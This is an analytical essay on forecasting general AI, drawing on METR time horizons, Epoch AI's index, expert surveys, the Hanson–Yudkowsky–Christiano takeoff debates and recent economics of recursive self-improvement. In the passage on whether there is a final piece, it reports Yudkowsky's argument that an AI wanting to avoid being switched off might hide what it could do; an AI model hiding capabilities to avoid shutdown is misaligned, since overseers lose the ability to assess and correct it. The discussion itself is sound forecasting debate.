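Trends in what AI systems can do avoid this problem, because they don't require an estimate for the brain. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which came out two and a half years later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of the company's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March.

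In METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR then corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, and others later estimated a doubling time of about four months. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest value is only a lower bound. We can't use it to determine whether progress has sped up or slowed down in 2026.

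If the horizon starts at 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a working month (about 167 hours) in spring 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in summer 2028. With the older doubling time of 196 days, the dates are early 2028 and the end of 2029.

It is unclear which of these horizons would be enough. Alexander argues that general AI doesn't need a horizon of years, since people can divide most projects into shorter pieces and companies survive when employees leave. But an employee who leaves after a year has spent that year learning the job. METR's tasks don't test this kind of learning, because they are fully described and clearly scored. A model with a horizon of a month could still start every task with no experience of the job. It would also fail half of the tasks that take a month.

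The forecasting group AI Futures combines the two approaches. Its model, described in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), uses METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "Automated Coder" would need, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. An Automated Coder is not general AI, so forecasting general AI from these estimates requires further assumptions.

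Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers more than software. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Since 2024 the best score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year, nearly twice as fast as before. If this continues, the leading model in mid-2028 will be as far ahead of Astra as GPT-5 was ahead of GPT-4. The index is a good measure of how fast AI is improving, but no score on it corresponds to general AI, so it doesn't measure how far there is left to go. If general AI required a score of 200, the trend would reach it around the end of 2028. If it required 300, the trend would reach it around 2035.

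### Why many heuristics take longer

People who hold the many-heuristics view also deny that a principle is missing, but they tend to expect general AI later. They think somebody has to gather the knowledge for each field separately, and that success in one field is weak evidence of success in the next.

Suppose cognitive work consists of 50 fields, general AI means mastering at least 45 of them, and each field has an 80% chance of being mastered by a given year. If one general method drives progress in all the fields, so that AI masters either all of them or none, general AI has an 80% chance of arriving by that year. If the fields are independent, the chance is only about 5%, because about ten fields will probably still be unmastered, and the definition allows at most five.

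Robin Hanson based a forecast on a view of this kind. From 2012 on, he asked experienced AI researchers how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, and saw no acceleration. At that rate, the full distance takes 200 to 400 years. But the deep learning boom began in the year he started asking, and in fields such as translation and image recognition, machines covered most of the remaining distance within about a decade. A larger model trained on more data also usually scores better in many fields at once, which counts against his forecast, though it is weaker evidence about work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

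In *Disagreements on AGI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, argue about how much the fields differ. Erdil thought an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely was about 30 years away. He expected five-per-cent annual economic growth, sustained for a few years, in about 35 years, while Barnett expected it in 10 to 15. Growth also depends on how the economy responds, so it is a less direct measure of AI than the ability to do remote jobs.

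Erdil treats abilities as advancing at separate speeds, though he doesn't say that intelligence is a collection of heuristics. He said models had improved enormously at mathematics but much less at carrying out plans, adapting when things change and using common sense, which he thinks matter far more to the economy. His example was Claude, which had been trained on many guides to a Pokémon game and still took about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

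He explains the difference with a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find hard what people find easy. Chess programs needed about a 100,000-fold improvement in compute and software to go from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. People's brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use, so evolution can't have done much to optimise them for chess. When people hardly differ in an ability, such as handling objects, evolution has probably optimised it heavily, and machines will have more trouble matching it. Erdil calls this a tendency with exceptions.

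Some of his evidence is out of date. He saw no clear trend in models' ability to carry out long tasks, but METR's horizon has since grown from about an hour to at least 16 hours, at least in software. He also said he had learned more from AI companies' revenue than from their models' mathematics. In 2023 he thought leading companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in about ten years, and by 2025 he expected this in 2028 or 2029. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had already passed $65 billion, so revenue, the measure he trusts most, has grown faster than even his revised forecast.

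The psychologist Steven Pinker raises a different obstacle. He says that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence isn't a quantity that can grow. It doesn't address the need for experiments, which could make progress slower in medicine, for example, than in mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

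### Combining the possibilities

Someone who is unsure whether an ingredient is missing can combine the forecasts for both cases. Suppose general AI by a certain year has a probability of 0.6 if nothing is missing and 0.1 if something is. With a credence of c in the no-missing-ingredient hypothesis, the overall probability is

0.6 × c + 0.1 × (1 − c)

A credence of 0.3 gives a probability of 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25, and a credence of 0.7 gives 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45. Two people on opposite sides of the argument therefore differ by only 20 percentage points on whether general AI will arrive by that year. Both should take the possibility seriously without counting on it.

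If the year passes without general AI, the same formula implies that someone who started with a credence of 0.7 should lower it to 0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9), or about 0.51. This is a substantial drop but far from a refutation, because the hypothesis did not guarantee general AI by then.

The 0.1 gets the least attention of the three numbers. Using it assumes that a missing ingredient would probably take a long time to find. If the chance of general AI by that year were instead 0.4 even with something missing, the two overall probabilities would be 0.46 and 0.54, and the dispute about ingredients would hardly affect the forecast.

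### How long would a missing idea take to find?

Alexander argues for a higher number in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He is responding to people who think language models can't become general AI, and he disputes their inference that general AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm.

His estimate relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that it lasts more than another x years is t / (t + x). The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the median wait for another advance of that size is nine more years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for an advance as large as deep learning is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. So even someone who thinks general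 AI needs a new paradigm should think there is a fair chance of discovering it by the early 2030s.

But the same law also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning. The estimate also depends on the date we count from. If the missing ingredient is a way for networks to keep old skills, a problem researchers have known about since 1989, the law gives a median wait of another 37 years and a 25% chance of a solution within about 12. The law predicts when some advance of a given size will arrive, which might not be the one that general AI needs. If several ideas are missing, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, the last of them could take much longer.

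Alexander has two reasons to expect a shorter wait. The number of AI researchers has grown very quickly, which should offset the tendency for ideas to get harder to find. And companies have little reason to look for another method while scaling works. He thinks that if scaling stopped working, they would try the proposals they already have, and progress would resume after a few months. This is plausible if one of those proposals is right, but a missing ingredient, in the sense used here, is one that nobody has thought of yet.

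Turning an idea into a working system also takes time. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says that companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. Byrnes made a more detailed estimate in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), assuming that the brain uses a learning algorithm nobody yet understands. Deep learning took about seven years to get from its 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like algorithm would take three to six years, because much of the hardware and expertise already exists. Including long training runs, he gives at least a 25% chance that the whole process would take less than ten years. He thinks the training itself might cost under $10 million, since a brain needs only about 10^24 operations to reach adulthood. These times are measured from when someone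 understands the algorithm, so they can't be used to predict when that will happen.

Some of Astral Codex Ten's readers objected that the difficulty is more specific than Alexander allows. One argued that language models lack an architecture for continual learning, and thought companies neglect the problem for commercial reasons, since they replace their models every few months and anything a customer's copy had learned would be lost at the next upgrade. If that is right, the problem's age is a poor guide to how long a solution would take.

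Another reader pointed out that finding a method of continual learning might not be enough if machines still needed far more demonstrations than people do. If a person learns a task after five or ten demonstrations and a machine needs a hundred times as many, someone would have to show it the task 500 to 1,000 times, which nobody would want to do.

Some well-funded researchers are already looking for a missing ingredient. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes people who have left leading AI companies to work on world models, on learning purely by trial and error, or on combining neural networks with symbolic rules. It quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying the field is back in an "age of research", but it finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

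OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also expects a large discovery. According to Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* (2026), Altman bets that a new architecture could improve on transformers as much as they improved on LSTMs, and suggests using AI to help find it. Marcus takes this as an admission that scaling won't produce general AI. But the new architecture could be a large gain without being necessary, and general AI could still arrive without it, only later or at greater expense.

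Whether AI can help to find a missing ingredient depends on what the ingredient is. Present systems could run thousands of experiments on how to keep old skills while learning new ones, but if the missing ingredient is the ability to form original concepts, they lack what the search requires. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show what such systems can't do, but they suggest that engineering skill has advanced further than scientific judgement.

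Yudkowsky had a simpler reason to doubt Cotra's late date. If deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, he argued, people had thirty years to find something better. A very late forecast therefore assumes both that known methods are slow and that nobody will find a faster one. This doesn't support any particular early date, but it is a good reason to think 0.1 is too low for years beyond the 2040s.

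### What current forecasts assume

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) in spring 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of general AI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The survey required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single slow field could delay the date, as in the example with 50 fields. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

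The expected date depends on the definition of general AI. In July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system, which has to meet a stricter standard, in October 2032. About the same number of people answered each question.

The earliest forecasts come from people who extrapolate effective compute or time horizons and set the requirement for general AI not far above current levels. That group includes Cannell, AI Futures and Crox's version of the biological anchors. Erdil also extrapolates, but from slower trends in abilities he considers more important. Expert panels mix all these views with doubts about whether known methods can ever be enough. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, about three quarters of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was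 unlikely to produce general AI. Someone can agree with that and still expect ordinary engineering to supply the rest.

A forecaster's date for general AI is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how likely they think the no-missing-ingredient hypothesis is. Suppose two forecasters both give a 40% chance of general AI by 2050. If the first gives 90% if nothing is missing and 30% otherwise, their credence in the hypothesis is one in six. If the second thinks the requirement is very large, and gives 50% and 20%, their credence is two in three.

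## If nothing is missing, will progress be smooth or sudden?

Forecasters call the transition from slightly below human ability to far above it the takeoff. A date for general AI doesn't tell us how fast the takeoff will be. People usually infer that it will be gradual if no ingredient is missing, because there is then no final piece to find that would lift machines a long way overnight. On this view, capability should rise as compute, data and algorithms improve, and nothing special should happen at the human level, which is only one point on a long scale.

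This inference also assumes that usefulness rises in step with capability and that AI systems don't change the rate at which AI improves. Either assumption may be false. The opposite inference, that a missing ingredient would cause a sudden jump, assumes that the ingredient will work well as soon as somebody finds it.

### Many tools or a few insights

In their 2008 debate, Hanson expected AI to develop like the Industrial Revolution, in which people invented and combined many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to produce a human-like AI. He thought more compute and self-improvement would then take it to superintelligence, far beyond any person's ability, within a few hours to a few years.

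People who have assessed the debate disagree about whose view the evidence favors. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that became the strongest Go player in the world by playing against itself, without studying human games. He said that events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own predictions had been. Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, but that these tools had never brought them close to general AI.

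The blogger 1a3orn reviewed the debate in 2023 and concluded that Hanson's predictions had done slightly better, though the result depends on how much weight each topic gets. Yudkowsky was right, for example, that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common sense, was not a promising route to general AI. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) suggests that Hanson's position has become less relevant, because he expected the first human-like AIs to be computer copies of human brains, and machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

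The scorers differ partly because Yudkowsky and Hanson each made several predictions. Language models have a simple, general design, as Yudkowsky expected. But they also had to absorb an enormous amount of human knowledge, and they improved over years at several competing companies. Both of these facts are closer to what Hanson expected. Nobody can yet score the two men's main disagreement, because it concerns what happens after machines reach human level.

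### Is there a final piece?

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, restated the case for gradual change in his essay "Takeoff speeds". He predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The economy would therefore grow by about 19% a year for several years before it grew by 100% in one year. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

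Finding a final piece could cause a jump in progress, whether that piece was a major insight (a "secret sauce") or a small missing part (a "missing gear"). Christiano didn't think there were good historical examples of either. In his view, people had usually known the key insight long before it mattered, or had found a weak version first and improved it for years.

Yudkowsky's counterexamples include the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb. The Wrights' aeroplane was the first of its kind to fly, but its first flight lasted 12 seconds and aeroplanes took years to become useful, which fits Christiano's pattern. The bomb is a better example because no weaker version came before it.

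The other evidence for a jump is the step from apes to humans, whether it came from size or from a new principle. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, which a chimpanzee's daily life hardly requires. A simple change could therefore have brought large gains in abilities that had not been selected for. AI companies do pursue useful abilities, so they should already have made any such simple change. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Sales soar overnight when it sets one up, but few companies would make that mistake.

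In a 2021 reply, Yudkowsky accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when designers are aiming for generality. But he thought the systems of the time covered many subjects without much depth. He saw no reason to think that a system with most of a human's depth would arrive well before one with all of it and have a proportionate effect on the economy. Governments might also keep the weaker system off the market, and an AI that wanted to avoid being switched off might hide what it could do.

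Christiano's answer weakens the comparison with apes, but even rich companies can leave a large improvement unused. For example, more than two years passed between the discovery that language models reason better step by step and the first model trained to do so at length. The big jump in scores on the ARC puzzles followed soon after. This was a sudden improvement in one ability, but it didn't double the world's output.

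Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find anything to bet on, because both expected steady growth until shortly before the end. They eventually settled on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. If this bet were the only evidence, someone who had trusted the two men equally should then have trusted Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano. But the bet was about how fast AI would learn mathematics, which is only loosely connected to what happens after AI reaches human level.

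### How small improvements become large ones

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. An improvement of nine percentage points per step turns a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
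|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

This requires no new principle, and it may be one reason systems that seemed like toys become useful within a year or two.

However, the calculation assumes that the system never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and repairs half of them, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, and it already finishes the 20-step task 36% of the time. The change may also be slow. If the error rate halves every year, the success rate per step takes more than three years to go from 90% to 99%. An economy also contains tasks of many lengths, and in the table a system masters short tasks well before long ones. Its total usefulness can therefore rise fairly smoothly even if each task becomes possible rather suddenly.

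Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what is measured. Gwern Branwen pointed out that GPT-3's error in predicting text mostly continued an existing trend, while its new abilities surprised nearly everyone. No one could have known in advance which level of error would make a model useful. Yudkowsky concluded that smooth curves do little to help predict the events people care about. Christiano replied that he would gladly forecast revenue, jobs or any other measure Yudkowsky proposed.

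The results from 2026 partly support both views. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index kept rising steadily, as Christiano would expect, while the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose sharply within about six months. A forecaster who knew only the index could not have predicted the date of that jump.

### What if an idea is missing?

Byrnes also expects a sudden takeoff, but his reason is that he thinks language models lack the core of intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once a new, brain-like method does anything that looks like a step towards general AI, researchers will need at most about 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes expects the transition to take at most two calendar years, and thinks a single training run might be enough.

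He argues that language models became useful early because they copy people, and that improving them much beyond human knowledge is hard. A method that learns from scratch would be more like AlphaZero. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it well past that. So the takeoff would be fast even if AI did none of the research.

Someone who shares Christiano's view might object that researchers would already have used larger networks, faster chips and many copies to make up for the method's early weaknesses, which would leave few easy gains for later. Byrnes replies that a slow takeoff requires a bottleneck that keeps the method below superintelligence for years while still letting it do impressive things, and he can't see what that would be.

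This is a fair challenge, but it's hard to know the bottlenecks of a method nobody has invented. For example, the right tasks to practise on might take years to design. Byrnes's account also allows for the new method to be weak at first. He expects it to spend a long time in small demonstrations before it matters, because it will attract little attention until it can do things that language models can't. If it started at 1% of their ability and tripled every year while they didn't improve, it would take about four years to catch up, but most people would notice it only in the last few months.

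Earlier ideas in AI developed slowly too. Researchers popularised backpropagation in 1986, but the deep learning boom didn't begin until 2012. Attention appeared in translation systems in 2014, and ChatGPT came out eight years later. Takeoff could be slow even if an ingredient is missing, as long as early versions of that ingredient are good enough to sell but take many years to perfect.

### When AI does AI research

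Known methods could also produce a sudden takeoff if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Christiano expects this to start gradually, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

Yudkowsky answered with the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases k new ones on average. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with k = 0.999 has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000, while one with k = 1.001 has grown by about the same factor. A very small improvement can therefore turn a process that dies out into one that explodes.

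But the explosion is sudden only because a generation in a bomb lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second. If a generation of AI lasted six months, k = 1.001 would mean waiting about 350 years for one doubling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes generation time as central but neglected, and shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if generation time quickly approaches zero. For example, if the first generation took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a year. Without such shrinking, progress can still be faster than exponential, for instance if each generation multiplies capability by more than the last one did.

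### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stop adding researchers and computers. Suppose that a model scores one point higher on Epoch's index and that using it raises research effort by a fraction x. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled every year, so the extra effort should eventually make algorithms better by about the same fraction x. Better algorithms act like extra compute, and the index has risen by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute. The next gain is therefore about 6.5x points. It is larger than the first if

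6.5 × x > 1

which requires x to be at least 15%.

To estimate the value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that improvement came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. At that rate, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. A gain of one point leads to a further 0.56 points, then 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. AI could therefore speed up progress considerably without setting off an explosion.

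The estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing. The result also depends on how much progress a given increase in research effort produces. Cunningham and colleagues assume a return of 1, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. With a return of 1.9, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, just below the estimated 9%. In a note for METR (2026), two of Cunningham's group say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

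### What the companies report

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and that engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The company later reported that Claude completed 26% of its AI research work with only high-level supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

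OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These figures show that researchers use AI far more than before, but they are weaker evidence of how much faster research goes. More lines of code don't necessarily mean better models, and spending measures cost, not results. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Even if that 26% of the work now took no time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

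OpenAI says its systems now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve.

### After full automation

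Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They think AI systems are on track to do most AI research within a few years. If systems as good as the best researchers cost about as much to run as today's models, one leading company's computers could do the work of millions of people. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

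This gives human level a special importance that the gradual view leaves out. As long as some of the work needs people, they limit the pace of research. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. Once AI does everything, that limit disappears, and each improvement in software enlarges the whole workforce.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on the return to research effort. Progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it's below 1, because good ideas then get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

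Limits on computing power and training time may well get in the way. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an explosion if these experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that AI hasn't yet reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Forecasters at AI Futures seem to expect an explosion soon. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

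Economic growth could remove some of these limits. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) adds a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. But this loop is slower, because chip factories and power stations take years to build, while companies can install new software in a day.

Faster progress may also be narrow. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, with progress speeding up until the part AI can't improve holds it back. They also think AI may become very good at work that a program can check, such as making code faster, well before it gets better at work that is hard to score.

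An explosion in AI research might therefore not supply a missing ingredient. Thousands of automated researchers could make language models much cheaper without finding out how to make them learn on the job. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way for narrow progress to become broad. A system optimizing only for higher benchmark scores might discover a method of learning efficiently from experience while in use.
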